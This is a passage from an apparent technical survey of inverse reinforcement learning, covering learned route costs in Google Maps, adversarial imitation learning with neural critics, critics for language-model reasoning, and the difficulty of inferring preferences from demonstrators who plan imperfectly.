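The turn-by-turn model has label bias. Maximum entropy did best on every measure, but most of its advantage over the fastest route came simply from learning costs. It beat the fastest route by six percentage points in distance matched, and the turn-by-turn model's learned costs beat it by five.

The researchers converted the learned costs to seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on interstate highways. Every road segment had a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds, which discouraged routes made up of many short streets.

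In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same team used the model to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. They also added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion to the model. According to their later paper *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, the extended model matched 82.6% of the distance and predicted at least 90% of the route correctly on 61.0% of trips. Models that predicted each turn from the destination and the driver's recent road segments matched about 62% of the distance, less than choosing the fastest route did.

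The model uses Bayes' rule to predict a driver's destination. The cost of the road already driven is the same for every candidate destination, so the evidence for each one depends on how much closer the driver has come to it, measured by the fall in V. If a taxi heads west, for example, destinations in the east become less likely.

### Planning on a world map

Each weight update requires planning over the whole map, which Shkurti considers reasonable only for small problems in *Learning Reward Functions*. The road network in Google Maps has about 200 million segments. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned costs for this network from 110 million trips made with navigation switched on.

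Google learned costs instead of a policy because costs take less computation to use. It can compute the cost of each road segment once, store it, and run a fast route search for any start and destination. It would have to evaluate a learned policy at every turn of every request.

For training, they combined an ordinary route search with soft value iteration. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), has four steps:

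1. Find the lowest cost to the destination from every segment, using Dijkstra's route-search algorithm.
2. Starting from those values, apply the soft update H times.
3. Let the learner choose its first H turns at random with the resulting probabilities, then follow the cheapest route.
4. Compare the learner's roads with the driver's and adjust the costs.

With H at zero, this method is the same as the margin method except in how it handles the margin. With H at one, it is the turn-by-turn model, and with no limit on H, it is maximum entropy. Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the standard maximum entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may compare all the options nearby and rely on rough estimates further away. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for that explanation because it was small.

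The limit also avoids a numerical problem. Drivers can circle a block any number of times, so Z may be a sum over infinitely many routes. If every junction leads to two more and each street has a cost below log 2, about 0.69, the number of longer routes grows faster than their probabilities fall, and the sum is infinite. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and saw training become unstable when costs came close to zero.

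They saved further computation by dividing the world into regions with separate cost functions, and by merging road segments where drivers have no choice of turn. Together, merging segments and splitting the busiest junctions made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on route quality.

### The gain in route quality

The researchers compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, from Cairo to Syracuse. They tried a weighted sum of features, a neural network, and a separate adjustment for every road segment, which requires 360 million parameters worldwide. The table shows how often the lowest-cost route exactly matched the traveller's. LEARCH is the margin method used for Crusher.

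| Method and form of the cost | Exact match, driving | Exact match, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| LEARCH, weighted features | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| LEARCH, segment adjustments | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted features | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, network and segment adjustments | 50.1% | 54.9% |
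| RHIP, weighted features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, network and segment adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For driving worldwide, RHIP raised exact matches from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers in the nine areas, the relative gain was about 24%. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust still described the study as the largest published application of the method that they knew of.

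The form of the cost function mattered more than the choice of probabilistic method. Letting the cost vary by road segment added about five points or more with every method, while RHIP beat standard maximum entropy by only 0.2 points for driving. But the segment-specific adjustments cannot be reused on other streets, and cost functions trained in one region did worse in others.

### What the largest adjustments revealed

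Barnes and colleagues inspected the learned costs by looking at the segments with the largest adjustments. The map was wrong about several of them. In Nottingham, it gave a road a high cost because it marked the road as private, based on a gate that is never closed. People drove through anyway, and training cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open where flexible posts blocked it, and training gave that segment a high cost. A road in Syracuse was closed only some of the time.

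These adjustments improve the directions people get, but treating them as drivers' tastes would be a mistake. The adjustment in Nottingham, for example, does not mean that drivers there like gates. Barnes and colleagues warn that, even after careful filtering of the data, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

### Reading the weights as preferences

Economists have used the same probability formula for decades, often to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under very high purchase taxes, then calculated the effects of cutting those taxes and raising the fuel tax. Lucas's criticism applies to such calculations, so the weights have to describe people's real preferences.

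The same formula can describe choices that vary for different reasons. In dynamic discrete choice, the variation comes from shocks the researcher cannot see, so a driver who takes road A on 15% of mornings may have an errand there. Those trips could also be mistakes. The weights are 0.90 and 2.64 either way, but closing road A would harm a driver who had an errand there and help one who took it by mistake.

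Tran and colleagues add that a flexible cost function can reflect many things besides preferences. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, have a child to drop off at school, or not know that the road exists. The detour may also be an error in the GPS record. They recommend putting legal and physical limits in the map itself, so that a closed road isn't treated as one that drivers dislike. They also object that Google's data come from a platform that influences which routes people take, so the trips may not show what the wider population prefers.

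Some predictions hold under every cost function that fits the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that researchers can estimate such quantities without first choosing one cost function. If road A closes, for example, the model predicts that B's share will rise from 80% to 94% under any costs that reproduce the observed frequencies, because B remains 16 times as likely as C. The prediction still depends on the formula correctly describing how drivers switch roads. A new toll on B is harder to predict, because the old trips don't show how drivers weigh money against time. Tran and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well learned costs predict responses to real changes such as these.

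## Learned critics, from simulated bodies to language models

Google's researchers could compare routes because they had a map of every street and a list of features for each one. A simulated body learning to walk has no such map, so it has to find out by trial and error what happens when it moves a joint. The features of a good gait are also hard to list. In 2016, researchers used neural networks for both players in the game. The cost player became a critic, which takes a state and an action and returns a number. The learner became a policy network, which improves by reinforcement learning.

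### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from a policy's occupancy measure, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × ( P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … )

The policy's expected total cost is the sum of each entry multiplied by its cost. On the farm, without discounting, a robot that keeps trying the mud enters the meadow once, at a cost of 2, and tries the mud twice on average, at a cost of 4 per try, so its expected total cost is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10.

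A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has the same total cost as the expert under every cost function, so it doesn't need a list of features. It also has the same policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives π(a | s). On the four roads, a learner could match the averages of road B without ever driving on it, but it could not match the occupancy measure that way.

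An exact match is impractical, because a few demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of the possible states and the learner would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon instead train the critic as a classifier, which can generalise to similar states. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step came from the learner and not the expert. The critic adjusts its parameters to increase

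E( log D(s, a) ) over the learner's steps + E( log(1 − D(s, a)) ) over the expert's steps.

The cost of a step is c = log D(s, a), which is lower where the behaviour looks more like the expert's. In terms of c, the critic's objective is the learner's cost minus the expert's, as in the road game, minus a penalty of −c − log(1 − eᶜ) averaged over the expert's steps. The penalty is smallest at c = log ½ and grows on either side, so it serves the same purpose as the limit on the size of the weights.

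Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Move the critic's parameters a small step in the direction that raises its objective.
3. Charge each recorded step log D, and estimate Q-values from the costs that followed it.
4. Make actions with high Q-values less likely, within a limit on how far the policy may change.

The limit in step 4 comes from trust region policy optimisation, an existing method. It matters because the estimates are noisy and the critic's costs apply only to the current learner. The drivers from the maximum entropy example can illustrate this, with a learner that still takes A on most trips. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives a formula for the best possible critic. With the labels used here, D is the learner's visits divided by the combined visits of the learner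 and the drivers.

| Road | Drivers' share | Learner's share | D | Cost, log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 72% | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| B | 80% | 26% | 0.25 | −1.41 |
| C | 5% | 2% | 0.29 | −1.25 |

The learner should move from route A towards route B, and it will. But the critic gives route C almost as low a cost as B, although drivers rarely take C, because the learner takes it even less often than they do. The critic's costs show where the learner differs from the drivers, not what the drivers want. A learner that replanned fully using these costs would take B on every trip, which is more often than the drivers do.

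### Hoppers, ants and humanoids

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. In the table, higher scores are better, and "linear costs" is a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching that uses the same policy network.

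| Body | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Linear costs | Neural critic | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

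With four demonstrations, the hopper trained by behavioural cloning barely moved, while the one trained with a neural critic matched the expert. Linear costs did equally well on the hopper, but the neural critic mattered on the ant and the humanoid. On the ant, linear costs led to worse behaviour than choosing actions at random.

Cloning did best on Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. With four demonstrations, the clone scored −11, compared with −67 for the learner with the critic and −43 for random actions. A small reward for entropy raised the learner's score to −32.

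The method needed fewer demonstrations, but it needed a great deal of practice, whereas cloning needs none. The four hopper demonstrations contain about 200 steps, but the learner took 25 million steps of its own, and 75 million for the humanoid. Ho and Ermon report that this is about as much practice as the experts needed to learn from the true costs.

### A critic that has nothing left to say

As the learner improves, the critic's training removes the differences in cost between steps. Once the learner matches the expert, the best critic returns ½ for every state and action, so every step has the same cost, log ½, which is useless to a new learner. In the three-round road game, by contrast, the final weights still gave road B the lowest cost.

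Saving the critic shortly before that point doesn't help much. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that costs from the end of training are hard for a new learner to use. The critic has been fitted to the latest policy's mistakes and may have lost what it learned about earlier ones. They reduced the problem by including the learner's steps from the previous 20 rounds in the critic's training data.

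### Building the policy into the critic

A different form of critic, which comes from guided cost learning, can keep the costs after the learner has caught up. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced guided cost learning in 2016. The maximum entropy method needs the sum Z over all possible trajectories, which nobody can compute for a body with unknown dynamics. Guided cost learning estimates Z from the learner's own trajectories, giving more weight to those that the current costs make likely but the policy rarely produces. As the policy improves, its trajectories become a better sample. According to Ho and Ermon, the original version of guided cost learning needs less practice than their algorithm, but only if simple linear models, refitted during training, describe the dynamics well.

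Finn and other colleagues then showed that this method amounts to training a critic of a particular form. For single steps, the form is

D = π(a | s) / ( π(a | s) + exp(−f) ),

where the critic learns f and the algorithm fills in the learner's probability π(a | s). When the learner matches the expert, D is still ½ everywhere, but this now requires exp(−f) to equal the expert's probability. So f = −log πᴱ(a | s), which varies from one action to another. For the drivers, f is 1.90 for road A, 0.22 for B and 3.00 for C. The differences of 1.67 and 2.77 are the same ones that the maximum entropy method found.

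The original form evaluates whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried it, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks because the critic overfitted and guided the learner poorly. On an ant task with 50 demonstrations, it scored 461. Evaluating single steps instead raised the score to 1,239, close to the 1,359 of Ho and Ermon's algorithm.

### Separating the cost from its shaping

For a task with many steps, −log πᴱ(a | s) is the extreme shaped cost, which contains only the expert's old policy. Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, therefore splits f into two networks:

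f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The network g is meant to learn the cost, and h is meant to account for the potential shaping. After training, the designer keeps only g.

A short derivation shows where Kang's conditions for this split come from. With a state-only cost c, deterministic dynamics and an optimal critic,

g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s) = c(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

for every state s and every state s′ that can follow it. Moving the terms in s to one side leaves γ( V(s′) − h(s′) ) on the other. The side with s does not depend on s′, so V − h must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of such links connect all the states, V − h has the same value everywhere, so g differs from c only by a constant.

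Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true cost depends only on the state, a learned cost that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must depend only on the state too. But many real costs depend on the action. On the farm, driving over the grass in the meadow costs 2 and trying the mud costs 4, so no function of the state alone can represent both.

### Moved walls and missing legs

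The researchers tested the method by learning costs in one environment, changing the dynamics and training a new policy on the learned costs. In random environments with 16 states, g recovered the true reward, and the new policy was optimal after the change. When g could also depend on the action, it learned a shaped reward, and the new policy was only slightly better than random.

In a maze, they moved the gap in a wall from one side to the other. Only the state-only version of their method consistently led the learner to the goal. The other learned costs favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

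In the hardest test, the method learned costs from a four-legged ant running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. A new policy trained on the state-only costs made the ant turn around and crawl on its two remaining legs, and scored an average of 130 over five runs, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. The policy from Ho and Ermon's algorithm, transferred directly, scored −59, and the ant didn't move forward. The learned cost captured the goal of moving forward, but training on it gave less than half the score of training on the true reward.

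Restricting the cost to the state also lowers performance when the body is unchanged. On a running task, the version that could use actions scored 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892. A designer therefore has to decide before training whether the costs will need to transfer.

### Unstable training and expensive practice

The learner and the critic change at the same time, so the learner may spend many rounds correcting a mistake that the critic no longer penalises. How the algorithm converts the critic's output, D, to a cost also matters. The cost log D is always negative, so a learner can lower its total by making the task last longer. That suits a hopper whose trial ends when it falls, but it could keep a delivery robot driving in circles outside the barn. Fu and colleagues use log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. In the road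 table, it is 1.57 for A and −1.12 for B. With their critic, this cost equals f + log π(a | s), so the learner minimises f while being rewarded for entropy.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for other formulas that make training more stable. These formulas are functions of the critic's raw output, which the paper treats as an estimate of the log ratio between the expert's visits and the learner's.

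The learner needs so much practice because it has to explore. In the tree with three actions at each of ten steps, it may explore all 59,049 paths, even though the demonstrations already show which part of the tree matters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy et al., 2023) uses the demonstrations to reduce this exploration, by starting the learner from states the expert visited. If the learner starts at the expert's last junction, it has only three options to compare. It can then start one junction earlier, already knowing what to do after that, and so on back to the root, comparing 30 options in all. In general, according to *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the practice needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task. Any of the algorithms in this section can start the learner from the expert's states in the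 same way.

A learner that always starts from the expert's states gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so Swamy and colleagues also consider mixing these starts with ordinary ones. The main limitation is the need to put the learner into a chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can place a real robot in mid-stride. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) instead uses a cloned policy to drive the learner towards the expert's states. This gave no visible benefit on the humanoid, where the clone was too poor to reach them. *The Virtues of Pessimism* describes adding the expert's trajectories, labelled with low costs, to the learner's stored experience, but a standard learner might still have to try every path in the tree to find out that the others are worse.

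### Learning to reason from answers

Language models have the same choice of methods. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a model on expert answers, is behavioural cloning applied to text. Reinforcement learning often works better for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but there is no such program for poetry.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use pairs of questions and expert answers to train a model to reason. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the demonstrations contain only answers. Cloning would require adding up the probability of an answer over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many. Cai and colleagues therefore use a critic that judges only the answer, and let the model find its own reasoning by trial and error.

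As the model's answers approach the expert's, a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess, with a ½ chance of being right, and its guesses add noise to the model's rewards. Cai and colleagues address this with a "relativistic critic", which reads the question with both answers, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie. When it can't distinguish the answers, a guess earns 0.5 on average, so a tie is the better choice. The model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie, so matching the expert brings a steady reward instead of a random one.

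The same language model plays both roles. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of earlier answers. Without this store, the model cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, like the learner that alternated between roads A and C, and training eventually collapsed.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5, an open model, in versions with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, the experts were published poets, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

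| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on self-written explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Preference training, expert's answer preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
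| Relativistic critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The critic beat every method that did not use an answer checker. On Countdown, the model learned to try combinations, detect failures and try others. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 61% as the number of tokens (short pieces of text) available for reasoning increased from 256 to 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 41%. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with an answer checker, and training needed more steps.

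Removing the critic's features one at a time lowered the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% without the comparison and 35.9% when the critic judged without reasoning first. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 35.7%. These scores have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the ranking of the features is uncertain.

This critic also remained useful after training. When it chose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament, the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from about 58% to 68%. But the mathematical tests may make the method look better than it is. A tie is the natural verdict when the model's final answer matches the expert's, so the comparison partly checks whether the answer is correct. Poems have no final answer to match, and during training on them the rewards of the model and the critic oscillated, though quality rose overall.

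### Critics that learn style

A critic rewards whatever separates the expert from the learner, and in text the easiest difference to find is often style. If human experts write short solutions and the model writes long ones, the critic can tell the two apart without checking any arithmetic, and the model then learns to write short solutions.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) measured this effect in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, and their critic scores individual tokens. They replaced the labels "expert" and "learner" with labels based on the final answer. A model's solution counts as a good example if it reaches the expert's answer, and as a bad one otherwise. The bad examples also include expert solutions with errors added, such as a changed number or a flipped sign,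 which have the expert's style but faulty reasoning.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% accuracy with the plain split and 56% with the new labels. Adding errors to expert solutions barely changed accuracy but made the critic better at ranking solutions. The correlation between its rewards and correctness was 0.18 with the plain split, 0.47 with the new labels, and 0.54 with the added errors. These results come from one model on one task, but the gains over the plain split are large.

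The new labels partly reintroduce the answer checking that the method was meant to avoid. On GSM8K the expert's final answer is the correct one, so comparing a model's answer with it is almost the same as checking whether the model is right. The approach has no obvious equivalent for poems or essays, where two good answers can be completely different.

Fanconi and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning for three models on three tests, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine and mixed academic subjects. With one score per solution, the learned rewards did better in seven of the nine cases. The three gains on GSM8K were 14 to 16 points, but the other four were less than 2 points, within the margin of error. A reward from an answer checker did better in all nine.

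Scoring every token gave more detailed feedback but made training less stable. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K was 86% with one score per solution and 38% with one per token. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, so the reward alone could not show whether training was working.

Token scores are more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers inserted an error into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. The drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, they had trained the critic on the same kinds of inserted errors, so it may be worse at finding the mistakes that models make on their own.

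A critic can supplement an answer checker. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a critic to find errors in sections of a model's reasoning and combines the critic's scores with a check of the final answer. This raised two models' scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 7.3 and 10.0 points over reinforcement learning baselines.

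## When the demonstrator makes mistakes

A critic trained to tell an expert from a learner rewards everything the expert does, including the mistakes. Other methods assume that the expert plans optimally or makes only random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. People overlook options, hold false beliefs and put off unpleasant tasks, and a method that treats this behaviour as evidence of what they want will learn the wrong costs.

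Without an assumption about how well the driver plans, very different explanations of the choice of road B fit equally well.

| Explanation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner who dislikes danger | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | Lowest cost |
| Contrary planner | −5.1 | −4.9 | −6.0 | Highest cost |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes B whatever the costs |

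Watching the driver on other maps would not distinguish these explanations. If B closes, the good planner takes A because 5.1 is less than 6.0, and the contrary planner also takes A because −5.1 is more than −6.0. The habit can include a rule to take A when B is closed, and a similar rule for every other map.

The choice of explanation matters when a system tries to help the driver rather than predict or copy the driver's behavior. If the system assumes the driver is a good planner, it chooses B. If it assumes a contrary planner, it chooses C, which then has the lowest cost, −6.0. If it assumes the driver acts from habit, all the roads are equally good.

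### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

If nothing is assumed about how the demonstrator plans, any cost function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the costs and always produce the observed behaviour. A system that has no other information about the true costs can therefore do very badly. Suppose it must choose between two roads whose costs lie between −1 and 1. The most it can lose relative to the better road is 2, by taking a road that costs 1 when the other costs −1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no other rule reduces it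 further.

Machine-learning researchers usually get around such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-cost pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Running the planner on the costs in the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour gives that behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn it into a planner that acts from habit, paired with zero costs. A few lines can also produce a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a cost of 1 for every action the person would not take. These empty explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

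How much a few lines matter depends on the case and on the programming language. In the example with three roads, those lines are longer than the rest of the program, so the argument doesn't work there. Someone could also invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. But in any ordinary language, a complete description of human behaviour would be very long, and a few more lines would add almost nothing to its length.

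Turning the planner into the contrary planner means reversing the signs of the costs and replacing "lowest" with "highest". This also barely changes the length of the program, so we cannot reliably use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept as true is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that settles all these questions contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

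This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it can be doubted because people do have goals, so the shortest program for their behaviour might well contain them. Even then, the habit and the contrary planner would be only a few lines longer. Without the conjecture, the argument no longer shows that simplicity favours a wrong answer, but it still shows that simplicity fails to single out the right one.

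### Assumptions about planning, and evidence from inside

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. One obvious assumption is that people do not try to get what they least want, which rules out the contrary planner.

A stronger assumption is that people make particular kinds of mistakes. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets a designer specify a planner with limits, such as biased beliefs or imperfect knowledge of the environment, and then estimates from behaviour how strongly each limit applies. The estimates depend on whether the designer has specified the right limits.

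In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, an approach that Armstrong and Mindermann had called promising. One version trained the planner on tasks with known rewards. The other started from an optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. In tests on simulated people with biases, both did better on average than methods that assumed optimal behaviour or near-optimal behaviour with random errors. Neither version learned the contrary planner in these tests, although the theory did not rule it out. But the neural network used as the planner was inaccurate, which much reduced the performance of both versions.

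Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game when she has a strong hand. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but an observer could distinguish them by seeing whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner.

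This means reading the code of a computer program or, for a person, knowing what brain signals represent, which is itself a hard problem. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so using it requires an assumption about when people answer such questions truthfully.

### Which errors a method can tolerate

Any practical model of human planning will be partly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors do harm for three common models, assuming the observer has unlimited data. One of them, the Boltzmann-rational model, makes better actions more likely in the same way as the turn-by-turn model in the taxi experiments.

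| Assumed model of the person | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong level of randomness | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong level of randomness | Wrong level of randomness, and others with no simple description |

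None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose someone puts off a repair that costs 100 now and will cost 200 in 50 weeks. With a discount factor of 0.98 per week, the later repair counts as only 73, so waiting makes sense. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude from the delay that the later repair costs at most 165.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the assumed discount factor, however small, leads to a large error in the inferred cost for some cost functions. The same holds for small errors in the observed behaviour. For example, if two roads cost 1.00 and 1.01, an entropy-regularised driver with λ = 1 takes the lower-cost road on 50.25% of trips. An observer who measures 49.75% will wrongly infer that the other road costs less.

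These results concern the worst case, and their measure of error ignores the scale of the costs. It therefore counts reversing the order of the two roads as the largest possible error, though a driver who followed the reversed order would lose only 0.01 per trip. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of costs might remove some of the bad cases. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors and better models reduced them.

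Villin and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by assuming that the expert's mistakes are equivalent to a small change in its cost function. The learned costs then transfer about as well as the expert performs. This fits Skalse and Abate's theorems, which show that the two random models tolerate exactly this kind of error. For example, a driver might slightly overrate the harm of an accident. Driving with a wrong map, however, may lead to errors that no small change in the costs would produce.

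### Options the driver did not consider

Someone who picks the best option they know of may still overlook a better one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

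The road example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a driver would accept 3 extra minutes of travel to avoid one point of danger. Then A has a cost of 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 minutes, B has a cost of 17 and C has a cost of 20. The driver has never heard of B, so they take A. Let t be the value of a point of danger in minutes.

- An observer who knows that the choice was between A and C infers that 10 + 3t ≤ 20, so t is at most 3⅓.
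- An observer who assumes that the driver also rejected B infers that 10 + 3t ≤ 14 + t, so t is at most 2.

Using the wrong set of options has ruled out the true value. A car that used any value below 2 would take A every day, at a true cost of 19 instead of 17.

The observer can even infer a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose a driver who knows roads A, B and C takes B, unaware that road D, which takes 13 minutes and has a danger score of 0.5, no longer has a toll. An observer who thinks the choice was between B and D will see the driver take the longer and more dangerous road, and conclude that the driver likes longer trips, danger, or both. If the observer instead assumes that the driver chose among all four roads, fitting the maximum entropy model gives weights of about 0.13 on minutes and 0.43 on danger, which are small but have the right signs.

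Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated human picked the best path from a random set of paths, and a robot inferred the costs assuming the human had chosen from a different set. The table shows how much worse the robot did than if it had assumed the correct set.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the human have the best option? | Average loss |
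|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these errors did not change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, including one of 24.7. Such losses can occur when the human's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumed the human had, as with roads B and D.

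Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This makes a reversed inference less likely but does not prevent ordinary errors. The robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed an option the shopper had not seen.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person's behaviour also changes with practice, but most methods assume a fixed policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated demonstrators who learned by trial and error on a 5-by-5 grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, and the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. An observer that assumed a fixed policy had barely raised that probability after 181 demonstrations.

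An observer can sometimes find out more about preferences from a demonstrator who is still learning than from an expert, provided the observer accounts for the learning. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows this and has no reason to prefer either button, so the observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other, so the observer can infer their preference.

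In most of Giles and Chan's tests, allowing for the demonstrator's learning was enough, even when the settings for how the demonstrator learned were wrong. Early demonstrations misled the fixed-policy observer more than later ones did, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also infers rewards from people who are still learning, but it assumes less about how they learn than earlier work on assisting such people.

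### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Another approach avoids describing how people make mistakes, and only limits how costly the mistakes can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit ε_k on how far that demonstrator's policy π_k falls short of the best. The method then keeps every cost function c that satisfies

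J(π_k, c) − min over π of J(π, c) ≤ ε_k for every k.

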